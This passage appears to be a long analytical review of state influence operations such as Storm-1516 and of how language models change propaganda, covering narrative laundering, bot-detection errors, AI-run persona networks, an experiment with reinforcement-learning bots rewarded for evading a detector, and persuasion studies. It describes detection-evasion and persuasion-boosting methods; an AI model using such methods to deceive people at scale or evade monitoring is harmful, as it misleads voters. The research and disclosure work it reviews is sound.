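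*State-sponsored agenda setting* (Warren, Linvill and Saucier, 2026) bases this argument on agenda-setting theory, which comes from research on the news media. According to the theory, heavy coverage of an issue leads audiences to treat it as important. Coverage can also affect which aspect of a subject comes to mind first. For example, two newspapers may both write about a president every day, one mainly about the war he is fighting and the other mainly about his money.

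The theory implies that the Twitter studies miss any effect on people who hear an invented story from a friend, in the friend's own words, because those people count as unexposed. It also implies that politicians may respond to what their supporters seem to be talking about, even if no supporter has changed their mind. Warren and colleagues cite research on Twitter which found that legislators were more likely to follow the public's choice of issues than to lead it, and responded most to their own supporters.

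Josh Goldstein, who studies online manipulation at Georgetown University, said in the university's *Full-Spectrum Propaganda, Explained* that states sometimes have another aim, which is to make people stop engaging with a topic altogether. Linvill and Warren (2023), in *Paths to Influence*, argue that an operation's goals shape its tactics, so one measure of success will not suit every operation. That is reasonable, but it also makes failure hard to recognise. Anyone can say that an operation which persuaded nobody "changed the conversation", so that claim has to be measured separately.

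### How Storm-1516 plants a story

Warren and Linvill measured an operation that Microsoft's analysts named Storm-1516. It has been active since 2023 and relies on narrative laundering, which means planting an invented story, passing it through paid or friendly accounts, and letting real users repeat it. Researchers call these three stages placement, layering and integration, terms borrowed from money laundering.

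In October 2023 the Nigerian news site The Nation carried the headline "Olena Zelenska spends $1,000,000 on Cartier jewelry, gets sales employee fired". The story about the wife of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, was invented, according to Clemson University's *Clemson Media Forensics Hub digs into Russian ‘narrative laundering’*. Other African news sites also ran it, and it spread on social media. In narrative laundering, placement is the first appearance of such a story online. Layering moves it to sources that look more respectable, such as a foreign newspaper. Integration begins when people who don't know its origin repeat it because they find it believable.

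Russian state-linked media have used a related trick, which Goldstein and Renée DiResta call deceptive sourcing. The outlets supported their articles with embedded tweets from journalists whom Russian troll factories had invented.

The Internet Research Agency posted as invented Americans, while Storm-1516 mostly pays influencers who already have large followings. Viginum, the French government's unit for foreign online interference, examined 77 of Storm-1516's stories and found no widespread use of bot networks to promote them, so bot detectors are of little use against Storm-1516.

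Bloomberg counted more than 190 Storm-1516 stories between August 2023 and April 2026, according to Meduza's *Russian disinformation network Storm-1516 is flooding the West with fake stories* (2026). Over 40 per cent targeted Ukraine, and another third concerned elections in other countries. One X account, Johnny Midnight, published almost 60 of them to more than 630,000 followers. X banned the account after Bloomberg asked about it, then reinstated it a week later without comment. Nobody has publicly identified its owner.

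Western officials believe Russian military intelligence, the GRU, backs the operation. Ukrainian intelligence says a GRU unit paid for the operation's servers. Former employees of Yevgeny Prigozhin's troll factory are also thought to work for the operation. Most of this comes from officials, some unnamed, and Ukraine is at war with Russia. The public evidence is weaker than the internal files that exposed the Social Design Agency.

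### Stories about elections

In 2025 Storm-1516 turned to Moldova's parliamentary election, targeting President Maia Sandu and the governing pro-European Party of Action and Solidarity (PAS). *Still marching on(line)*, by Nazari, Buziashvili and colleagues, describes a set of fake websites, most of which existed to publish one story each.

EU Files published about 200 articles between 31 July and 5 August. Software had apparently rewritten all but one of them from real news. The remaining article accused PAS of corruption, and the site stopped publishing about a day after posting it. The articles carried the names of an editor and journalists at Digi24, a Romanian news outlet. A second site posed as a British news service and reported that Sandu had agreed to take chemical waste from France. A third copied PAS's own campaign site and added a page of promises the party had never made.

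Influencers, anonymous "news" accounts and fan accounts for famous people such as Ivanka Trump then shared the stories. Nazari and colleagues say the fan accounts spread the content to millions of followers. Very few of these followers can have been Moldovan voters. The researchers think much of the material was meant to weaken support for Moldova among Western conservatives. Eight other sites published the stories in Romanian, the language of most Moldovans, but it is unknown how many Moldovans read them.

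The main evidence for a single producer is the websites, which were new, borrowed journalists' names, used similar filler and often published nothing more after their story. The accounts are weaker evidence. The team listed accounts that had shared the EU Files article and checked whether they also shared the other stories, but a sincere opponent of Sandu might do both. The researchers accept that some of the most active accounts belong to real pro-Russian influencers.

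PAS kept its majority. That does not show that the stories failed, since they were partly aimed at foreigners.

Before Germany's election in early 2025, people connected with Storm-1516 set up over a hundred fake news sites. Their stories accused politicians of sexually abusing children and claimed that the election was rigged. During the 2024 American campaign, one invented story accused Kamala Harris of a hit-and-run. In the first quarter of 2026, Storm-1516 produced stories at twice the rate of a year earlier. Several dozen were about Hungary, where Viktor Orbán lost the April election, and more than 25 were about Armenia, which was due to vote in June.

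Bloomberg expected Russia to step up its disinformation before the American midterms of November 2026. The group that found the fabricated celebrity videos of September 2026 attributed them to Matryoshka, a different Russian operation from Storm-1516, so the videos do not confirm the forecast for Storm-1516.

### Eleven invented purchases

Warren and colleagues measured the effect of Storm-1516 on conversation by studying 11 stories from July 2023 to December 2024. Each claimed that Zelenskyy or his wife had bought something extravagant, such as two yachts, a French vineyard or a Bugatti sports car. None of the stories was about an election.

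The purchases gave the researchers an unusually clean measure. Hardly anyone had mentioned Zelenskyy and Cartier together before the story appeared, and it is difficult to discuss the story without using the word "Cartier". For each story they could therefore calculate

share = posts on X with both "Zelenskyy" and the keyword / all posts on X with "Zelenskyy"

They also counted variant spellings and his wife's name. They needed only the number of posts, so they could use a commercial monitoring service instead of collecting millions of posts, as Warren explained in Jackson and Hendrix (2026), *Researchers Say Propaganda Doesn't Have to Persuade to Work*.

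For each story, they compared the share in each week after its release with the average over the four weeks before the release, then averaged the changes across the 11 stories. They did the same for worldwide Google searches, using Google Trends' relative scores for how often people search for a term. To see whether the stories increased talk of corruption in general, they also had a language model label a random sample of 40,000 posts about Zelenskyy.

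| Measure | Average in the four weeks before | Change in first week | Change in second week | Change in third week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Posts on X with the story's keyword | under 0.1% | +7.6 points | +0.9 | +1.6 (not significant) |
| Posts on X implying that Zelenskyy is corrupt | 10.2% | +6.8 points | −0.6 (not significant) | −0.6 (not significant) |
| Google searches with the keyword, relative to all searches for Zelenskyy | 0.1% | +5.3 points | +2.5 | +0.8 |

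In the week after a new story, about 8 per cent of posts about Zelenskyy on X mentioned it. At the average volume of 75,000 posts a day, that would be around 40,000 posts that week. Linvill said that any marketing company would celebrate such a figure. The share varied widely, reaching 10 or even 20 per cent for some stories, and with only 11 stories the margin of error for the average runs from about 4 to 11 per cent.

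The keyword result is convincing evidence that the operation put new subjects into the conversation, because an outside event is unlikely to have made thousands of people connect Zelenskyy with a Bugatti in the same week. The rise in talk of corruption is harder to interpret. The operators could have released stories when American aid to Ukraine was already in the news, and talk of corruption also spiked at times when there was no new story.

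Two research assistants checked 299 of the language model's labels and found that it had recognised only 58 per cent of the posts that implied corruption, although 87 per cent of its corruption labels were correct. The true share of corruption talk was therefore probably nearer 15 per cent than 10. If the model made errors at the same rate every week, the rise is still real. But the model may recognise a post about a $75 million yacht more easily than a vague insult, in which case it would have exaggerated the increase.

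To check whether bots had written the posts, Warren and colleagues repeated the analysis without the fifth of users who had the fewest followers, since bots often have few. The results were similar or stronger. The Google results also suggest that real people were involved, because people who search for a story have presumably heard of it. However, somebody who searches for "Zelenskyy Bugatti" may be checking a claim they doubt.

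#### Talk and belief

The share of posts that mention a story does not measure how many people believe it. If 100,000 people discussed Zelenskyy in a given week and 8 per cent of the posts mentioned the yachts, a thousand committed opponents of aid could have written all of those posts without anyone else believing the story. Posts that mock or question a story also contain its keyword. The language model classed only 0.3 per cent of all posts about Zelenskyy as fact-checks of corruption claims, so debunking cannot account for much of the total, but the posts still do not show what their readers thought.

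Fact-checkers covered nearly every story, often quickly. Warren and colleagues take the small number of fact-checking posts as a sign that fact-checking is weak, with corruption claims outnumbering corrections by more than 27 to 1. This ratio is a little unfair to fact-checkers because it counts every accusation of corruption against Zelenskyy, and most had no connection with the 11 stories. The Bugatti story is a better example of the weakness. The BBC and others debunked it and Bugatti threatened to sue, yet it reached at least 12 million users on X, according to Kyiv Independent's *Russia-based disinformation network linked to fake story about Zelenska's Bugatti purchase*. X shows the number of views, not users, so the story may have reached fewer people.

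Talk of corruption returned to normal by the second week after each story, and over the full 78 weeks the 11 stories raised it by only about one percentage point, from roughly 10 per cent to 11. Warren and colleagues suggest that if Storm-1516's other stories did as well as these, the operation held 7 to 10 per cent of the conversation about its chosen targets throughout the period. This is a big assumption, because the 11 stories were 17 per cent of its known output in those months, and tales of a president's luxury shopping may spread better than most. Researchers told CBS News that the stories also played into existing concerns about corruption in Ukraine.

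The result is even less certain for elections. An invented story about a presidential candidate competes with everything else that campaigns, journalists and millions of voters post about them, so a story that made up 8 per cent of the talk about Zelenskyy might make up far less of the talk about Harris or Trump. It might make up more in a small country such as Moldova, or in a local race with little news coverage.

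There is some evidence that the talk reached politicians. JD Vance, then a senator, repeated the yacht story when explaining why he opposed further aid to Ukraine, and Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene shared it. Both already opposed the aid, so the story gave them another argument for their position. To show an effect on policy, researchers would need to find a politician whose vote it changed.

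### Did bots set the agenda in Ohio?

*Social bots as agenda-builders* (Arceneaux, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) examined Ohio's 2022 midterm elections using 935,021 tweets from May to November. The tweets came from 32 campaign accounts, 47 newspaper accounts, members of the public who used election keywords, and 2,064 accounts that the classifier Tweetbotornot had labelled as bots.

They sorted the tweets into 17 issues using keyword lists, then used Granger tests to check whether one group's earlier posts on an issue helped to predict another group's later posts. The comparison of the trolls' retweets with Trump's polls used a similar method.

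Bots led the campaigns on four issues, and led the press and the public on one each. Their tone mattered more than their choice of issues. When bots became more negative or positive, the campaigns tended to follow, and the effect was about twice as strong for negative tone. Republican campaigns appeared slightly more susceptible than Democratic ones. The researchers called the bots' impact "moderate" in the University of Florida's *Social bots used in political campaigns can amplify messages and influence sentiment*.

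If the threshold was the usual 5 per cent, chance alone would produce about one positive result in 17 tests, which is the number of issues found for the press and for the public. The probability of getting the campaigns' four issues by chance would be about 1 per cent if the tests were independent.

A bigger problem than chance is that the whole result depends on 2,064 labels from one classifier, with an account counted as a bot if it scored above 0.5. Classifiers often mistake people for bots, and they disagree with one another. Tweetbotornot, Botometer and the 50-tweets-a-day rule gave very different results for the same 122,884 accounts from political debates in five countries.

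If many of the Ohio "bots" were keen party supporters, the study describes ordinary politics, in which activists raise an issue and candidates take it up. Consistent with this, the public led the bots on eight issues, while the bots led the campaigns on four. People taking part in the same debate as everyone else would produce this pattern, but so would software that repeats popular posts.

Even with perfect labels, the tests cannot rule out a common cause, and neither could the comparison with the polls. For example, when the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion in June 2022, individual users could react within minutes, while a campaign might need a day to agree on a statement.

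Phillip Arceneaux, who led the study, went further in an interview for *How bots influence Ohio elections on social media* (Donaldson, 2026). He said that bots had "elbowed the campaigns" into discussing some issues more than they wanted to, and that influence now depends on who controls the most bots. The study did not identify who ran any of the accounts or test the effect of varying the number of bots. A better test would check a random sample of the 2,064 accounts by hand, then repeat the analysis on those that were automated.

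### X's Chinese accounts and the data centres

Influence operations can also affect public debate when people overestimate them. On 27 August 2026 X announced that it had found a bot farm of about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts. Around 200 of them, or 0.1 per cent, had posted in ways that X said could manipulate the American debate about artificial intelligence and energy. Much of that debate concerns the data centres that run AI systems, which local people in many places oppose because of noise, pollution and electricity prices.

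Press reports differed in how cautiously they treated the disclosure. *X claims it found a Chinese bot farm* (Moon, 2026) presented it as the company's claim, while *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging* (Nitzberg, 2026) presented it as fact. The headline *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (Walker, 2026) made the 200 accounts sound like a cause of the opposition to data centers, although, according to the summary below it, polls already showed widespread opposition.

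X had published screenshots but no account names, so Linvill searched a Clemson archive of suspended accounts for #capacityauction, an obscure hashtag visible in one screenshot. He found 90 posts, all from January, by at least 59 accounts. Each account had posted two or three times before X suspended it. None of the posts had received a like, reply or repost, and Linvill called the episode a "non-story". According to *X's Chinese data centre bots had almost no audience* (Stan, 2026), many of the posts linked to local news about an electricity auction, and others carried cartoons of data-centre owners getting rich while families opened their bills.

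His search covered one hashtag, so it may have missed other posts by the remaining 140 or so accounts. Posts without engagement may also have had a few views. X gave no figures for reach, but its announcement soon had 3.2 million views, so far more people must have read about the Chinese posts than had seen them.

Opponents of data centres had already been accused of foreign influence. Earlier in 2026, hundreds of people in Box Elder County, Utah, protested against a planned 40,000-acre data centre. Its lead investor, the television personality Kevin O'Leary, said he had "irrefutable" evidence that the organisers were "proxies for the Chinese government". He later admitted that he had no evidence and now faces a defamation suit. Richards (2026) argues in *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* that such claims are increasingly common because they make dissent easier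 to dismiss.

President Trump also blamed China for the anger. *Trump says China is driving anger at US data centres* (The Star, 2026) reports that people living near a data centre in Virginia disagreed and told reporters about the noise, fumes and gas turbines. On 3 November Americans voted on 41 local measures about data centres, by CNBC's count, and sided against the industry in nearly all. These were real voters, regardless of what the 200 accounts had posted in January. The results do not show how many people the accusation had discouraged from speaking at a meeting or signing a petition, which is where it could do the most harm.

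A government can make the same move with more force, as Vietnam's did when it pressed Facebook to remove critics as "false accounts".

### Calling opponents bots

The Yandex episode of October 2026 shows how readily people believe that their opponents are automated. Posts on X claimed that the drone strikes had silenced Russian-run accounts among supporters of Trump, the AfD and the British party Reform UK. Six of the most widely shared posts had 6.3 million views in total. Lead Stories' *FAKE Chart Shows Future AfD Bot Activity Drop* (2026) pointed out that the anonymous chart of pro-AfD activity included days that had not yet happened. By then the newspaper Le Parisien had repeated the claim about the strikes.

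Graphika's *Yandex Strikes, Russian Bots and Influence Operations* compared the claims with Graphika's own records of these communities. On Sunday 11 October, 1,022 AfD-related accounts published 40,365 posts, 4 per cent fewer than the 42,040 that 1,037 accounts published a week earlier. That fall is well within the normal range, since the Sunday total had changed by as much as 38 per cent from one week to the next over the previous 11 weeks. None of the communities lost its active accounts or its heaviest posters.

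Graphika's figures show that the sudden silence, which many people took as proof that the AfD's online support was Russian, never happened. Some of these accounts could still be fake, because a fake account run from somewhere other than Yandex's servers would also have kept posting.

Bot detectors have made such suspicions look scientific. In Tagesspiegel Background, the critics of Botometer report that they used the tool to find the three followers of the Weizenbaum Institute, a Berlin research centre, that it rated most likely to be bots. They wrote to all three accounts and received a reply from each.

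The base-rate problem also applies when people judge for themselves which accounts are bots. If five of the 100 accounts arguing against someone in an election debate are bots and she dismisses 20 as bots, at least 15 of those 20 are people. She loses whatever she might have learned from them, and they have reason to resent her.

Some researchers think this suspicion serves the operators' purposes. A security analyst told CBS News that the false stories about Ukrainian corruption are meant partly to "erode trust" in leaders and institutions. Goldstein said that exposing propaganda tactics can itself reduce trust in the information people see, an outcome some states want. Wilde (2024) argues that exaggerated fears of foreign influence may damage trust in institutions as much as the propaganda does, and may make politicians lose faith in the public. Warren and colleagues also acknowledge this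 danger, quoting a warning that fixating on foreign disinformation can foster a "conspiratorial outlook" in which dissenters seem merely to repeat what foreign spies tell them.

These arguments are about what could happen, and none is supported by measurements of trust before and after a disclosure. They also don't justify secrecy, which would leave the operations running and give people another reason for distrust. The details of a disclosure matter more. If X had published the names of the 200 accounts, the dates of their posts and the number of people who saw them, reporters could have checked within hours whether China had anything to do with the anger at data centres.

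## What language models change

Not counting retweets, nearly half of the South Korean officers' tweets in 2012 were copies, because the officers weren't rewarded for the effort of writing new ones. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, can write a different tweet for every account within seconds. Such models could make text and images cheaper to produce, let accounts answer voters without a human operator, and write messages that persuade better than a hired writer's. There is good evidence that operators already use models to publish more. The evidence for unattended accounts is weaker, and the evidence on persuasion comes mainly from experiments with paid volunteers.

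### Cheaper text and images

DCWeekly posed as an American news site and helped spread the invented story about Zelenskyy's yachts. Its operators published such stories among a constant supply of ordinary news. Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (*Generative propaganda*, 2025) collected the 22,889 articles the site published between April and November 2023, during which its operators switched to AI.

Until 20 September the site copied articles word for word, mostly from the American site The Gateway Pundit and the Russian state broadcaster RT. After that date the wording was new, but the facts, quotations and pictures still matched stories that Fox News or Russian state media had run the same day. One article carried a notice that OpenAI's GPT-3 had generated it. Others included leftover model output describing the slant of the text, such as a cynical tone towards NATO.

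Daily output rose to 2.4 times its earlier level. The site had published unusually little in the two months before the switch, so the researchers used the busier months before those as their baseline. They could not rule out that other changes, such as extra staff, contributed to the increase.

The range of subjects also widened. The researchers measured this range by entropy, H = −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of an article that belongs to topic i. An article about a single topic scores zero. The average rose about 55 per cent, from 0.29 to 0.45. Because the model could add the slant, the operators no longer needed sources that already shared their politics. The model also scored articles for importance, which presumably helped the operators choose among them.

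The team showed 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch and ten published after it. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with an article's main claim. The AI-written articles were slightly less persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site equally credible. Professional writers at partisan outlets had written the older articles, so a 2023 model roughly matched them. But the operators had been taking those articles for free, so the switch gave them volume and original wording but no added persuasive power. The study measured the site's output and the reactions of people who had agreed to read the articles, but not the reactions of its real audience.

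More text helps an operation only if a shortage of text was limiting it. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a user linked to Rybar, a Russian network on Telegram and X, who had ChatGPT write seven tweets from one prompt. Six appeared on different X accounts. The most viewed had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least viewed had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. OpenAI concluded that the number of followers probably mattered more than the use of AI. The company has an interest in that conclusion, and operators can buy views, but the comparison is still useful because all the tweets came from the same prompt.

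AI does not necessarily replace staff either. The same publication describes a user linked to Chinese law enforcement who asked ChatGPT to edit reports on covert campaigns. The reports suggested that the campaigns employed at least hundreds of people and used thousands of fake accounts. ChatGPT refused to plan a campaign against the Japanese prime minister, but later reports suggested that the operators had gone ahead without it.

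### Accounts that answer for themselves

In 2023 Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer, of the Botometer team, described 1,140 Twitter accounts that appeared to use ChatGPT. They called the network fox8, after a website it promoted. They found it because some accounts had posted ChatGPT's refusals, which included phrases such as "as an AI language model". This method misses operators who filter out the refusals. The accounts used stolen pictures, replied to one another and promoted suspicious websites, so their purpose seems to have been commercial.

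In 2024, Clemson's Media Forensics Hub found at least 686 accounts on X that had posted more than 130,000 times since January, largely in reply to other users and mostly in support of Trump and Republican candidates. The operators first used OpenAI's models to write the posts, then a version of Meta's Llama 3 without the usual safety restrictions. The accounts averaged only about 190 posts each, few enough to escape a rule that flags high activity.

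In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, disclosed a more automated case. The operators used Claude to write comments and to decide when more than 100 false personas should comment, like or share, according to Infosecurity Magazine. The personas interacted with tens of thousands of real accounts on Facebook and X, but none of their content went viral.

Disclosures from 2026 show operators automating more of the work other than writing. OpenAI's *June 2026 Threat Report* (2026) describes accounts that asked ChatGPT for code to log in to several platforms and manage interactions there. They also invented American and Chinese immigrant personas to encourage an influencer who criticised the United States. The report covers two networks, both probably Chinese, one of which produced comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity prices. OpenAI reported this more than two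 months before X announced that it had found Chinese accounts posting on the same subject.

In August 2026, OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* exposed a campaign in which people still did much of the work. The operators asked ChatGPT, in Russian, to write posts promoting a supposed think tank, the International Burke Institute, and replies to real users of the newsletter platform Substack. Most posts had few views, although the operation's Telegram channels generally had 10,000 to 20,000 followers each.

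These disclosures are incomplete. A company can see what people ask its own models, but not what they ask models running on their own computers, and it chooses which cases to publish. Many companies also do not say which model version an operator used. An exception is Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers December 2025 to August 2026 and includes influence operations. The misuse cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. Its more capable Fable and Mythos models appeared in only one, an attempt to copy a model's abilities.

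### Detection when every account writes differently

Researchers caught most of the accounts in Twitter's archive of campaigns by looking for identical posts and simultaneous retweets. Schroeder, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy*, warn that AI-run accounts can avoid these similarities by varying their wording and timing. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* points out that an operator can paraphrase a claim and still benefit from repetition, which makes the claim seem truer.

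Software that recognises AI-written text is an unreliable way to find false accounts. Ferrara cites a 2019 study in which even experts struggled to recognise text by GPT-2, a much weaker model than today's. Yang and Menczer found that such software could not separate the fox8 accounts from people. Real voters also use AI to translate or polish their posts, so even a perfect detector would not distinguish them from false accounts.

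Other signs remain when the wording changes. The fox8 accounts stood out by how they interacted, and a platform can still detect accounts that share a phone or bank card. But language errors are becoming less useful for attribution. The Russians behind the Burke Institute told ChatGPT to remove signs of their origin from the English text. The institute's website, whose articles did not come from ChatGPT, still called Germany's traffic-light coalition "the Svetofor coalition", using the Russian word for traffic light.

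Accounts that adapt their behaviour are even harder to detect. *Human, AI, and Hybrid Ensembles for Detection of Adaptive, RL-based Social Bots* (La Gatta, Subrahmanian and colleagues, 2026) analyses a five-day experiment on a private imitation of a social network. Of its 305 accounts, 80 were bots promoting positions such as a wealth tax. Their controller had learned by trial and error when to post, like, follow or stay quiet, earning rewards for influencing users and penalties when a detector suspended an account. The researchers recruited 225 Americans, 86 of whom took an active part and could report suspected bots each day.

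| Method | Flagged accounts that were bots | Bots caught |
|---|---|---|
| Participants' reports, weighted by each person's accuracy | 67% | 51% |
| BotBuster, a classifier | 56% | 60% |
| Llama 3.1 (70 billion parameters) | 49% | 48% |
| Mistral (24 billion parameters) | 51% | 95% |
| Random forest trained on 2011 data | 51% | 100% |

The random forest labelled every account a bot and was right 51 per cent of the time, so about half the accounts in this comparison must have been bots. By the same figures, BotBuster wrongly flagged about half the people as bots. In a real debate, where bots are much rarer, nearly all the accounts it flagged would belong to people.

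The participants look better in the table partly because the researchers weighted their reports using the correct answers. A platform could do this only if it regularly checked its users' reports. Thirty-eight of the bots went unreported. The participants did not improve over the five days, although nobody told them whether their reports were right. Accounts reported several times were more likely to be bots. Of the accounts reported once, 47 per cent were bots, compared with 86 per cent of those reported four times, although only seven accounts were reported that often.

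Retraining the detectors on some of the experiment's own accounts raised Llama's F1 score from 48 to 75 per cent. Adding the participants' reports gave better results than either people or software alone, because the two mostly flagged different accounts. To use this method during an election, a platform would need confirmed bots from the campaign it was trying to stop, and it would have none at the start.

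### Chatbots that change minds

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest experiments on AI persuasion. In them, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues with one of 19 models, the most advanced of which were GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 and Grok-3. Each model argued for a set position, and participants rated their agreement with it on a 100-point scale before and after. The conversations raised agreement by 9.4 points on average, compared with people who had no such conversation.

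The model's instructions mattered more than personal information about the user. Adding that information raised the model's persuasive effect by less than one point, while telling it to supply facts and evidence made it 27 per cent more persuasive than just telling it to be persuasive. The same instruction also made the most persuasive models less accurate. For the March 2025 version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78 to 62 per cent.

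Operators would not need the largest models. The researchers trained a program to choose the most persuasive of at least 12 possible replies, and used it with a version of Llama 3.1 small enough to run on an ordinary computer. This raised the model's persuasive effect from about 6 to 9 points, matching the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Someone running that system privately would leave no record with an AI company.

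Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, with elite debaters and professional canvassers. The models were more persuasive than the debaters by 4.6 points and the canvassers by 5.9, although both groups had prepared and could win up to £1,000. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write an average of 54 words, while the models produced 294 words almost instantly. Models limited to human length and speed did no better than debaters who had practised against the models.

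That result matters for social media, where most replies are short. A model limited to short replies may match a good human persuader at far lower cost, but it no longer outperforms one.

Five to ten months later, the effect had also faded from 12.9 to 1.9 points for the models and from 7.3 to 0.4 points for the human persuaders. The last figure is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

### Why a stranger's post is different

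The participants had agreed to a conversation and were paid for it. In the 2026 study, they spent a median of 14 minutes on each conversation, with no other user interrupting. But a voter who gets a reply from an unknown account can ignore it, ask a friend about it or look at the profile.

In one condition of the 2025 experiments, people read a 200-word message by the model instead of conversing with it, which is closer to reading an ordinary post. GPT-4o's conversations moved people 2.9 points, or 41 per cent, more than its messages did, which implies that the messages moved people by about 7 points. But participants had to read the message, and most posts on X are much shorter.

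The average effect on an electorate is the share of voters who have the conversation multiplied by the average effect on each of them. If 1 per cent of voters had a conversation like those in the 2026 study, the average attitude would shift by about 0.13 points that day and 0.02 points some months later. Hackenburg and colleagues expect reach to matter more than persuasiveness in practice, because the number of people who see a message varies far more than its effect on each person.

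The experiments also measured views on policies rather than how people voted. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) found that models could get people to sign petitions and donate money. But the conversations that changed attitudes most were not necessarily the ones that led people to act.

### Will swarms of AI accounts sway elections?

In a January 2026 article in *Science*, Schroeder and colleagues forecast a larger change. They define a malicious swarm as a set of AI-run accounts that keep lasting identities and memories, pursue a common aim while varying their tone, adapt to reactions, need little supervision and can work across platforms. They accept that the Internet Research Agency's tweets had no detectable effect on opinions, but attribute this partly to human staff being expensive and slow, limits that AI could remove.

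Their main concern is that a thousand apparently independent accounts could create a false impression of agreement, not that a swarm would win arguments. They also warn of harassment and operators who publish masses of articles for AI developers to collect as training data. They suspect that the pro-Kremlin "Pravda" network, which duplicates articles across hundreds of sites with few human readers, already does this. They describe the harms as conditional and note that platforms' rules and public scepticism could limit them.

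Felix Simon and Sacha Altay, by contrast, argue in *Don't Panic (Yet)* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, that commentators greatly overestimated AI's effect on the 2024 elections. They say that voters already have party loyalties and that any new message competes for limited attention. Campaigns, candidates and other groups spent more than $15 billion on the 2024 American elections, yet studies of political advertising find very small effects. When researchers removed political advertisements from some people's Facebook and Instagram feeds for six weeks before the 2020 election, they found no effect on turnout or on views of the candidates.

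Some false AI content circulated in 2024, including a call to up to 20,000 New Hampshire voters in which an imitation of President Biden's voice discouraged them from voting. But the Alan Turing Institute found no significant evidence that AI had changed election results, according to Tech Policy Press's *The AI Election Panic*.

Simon and Altay's evidence is strongest on persuasion by messages that people recognise as campaigning. It is less relevant to false consensus, because an advertisement does not give the impression that many ordinary people share its view. Their examples also come from 2024 or earlier, before the models in the 2026 experiments existed. Schroeder and colleagues do not present a case in which a swarm influenced an election.

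The disagreement is over what limited the older operations. AI removes the limit if it was the cost of writing, but changes little if it was the difficulty of getting voters to pay attention. The Rybar tweets favour the second explanation, since tweets produced in the same way reached very different audiences. They do not rule out Schroeder and colleagues' forecast, because a swarm might gradually win followers of its own.

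### What the elections of 2026 have shown

Gordon (2026), in *How Russia uses AI to meddle in midterm elections*, writes that most Kremlin bots are now AI chatbots and that Russia no longer needs a troll factory. The fabricated celebrity videos that appeared before the US midterms are weak evidence for that claim, because buying views does not require bots that can hold a conversation. It is also uncertain who made the videos. An analyst quoted by Gordon links such deepfakes to Storm-1516, while others blame Matryoshka.

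The Nigerian accounts in Hungary mostly followed people and wrote little, so a language model would have added little to that operation.

Political campaigns may come closer than trolls to the conditions of the experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues cite reports from 2026 that campaigns use AI to exchange text messages with voters, including a company's case study of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. A voter who answers a campaign's text has at least chosen to talk, unlike a person scrolling past a troll's reply.
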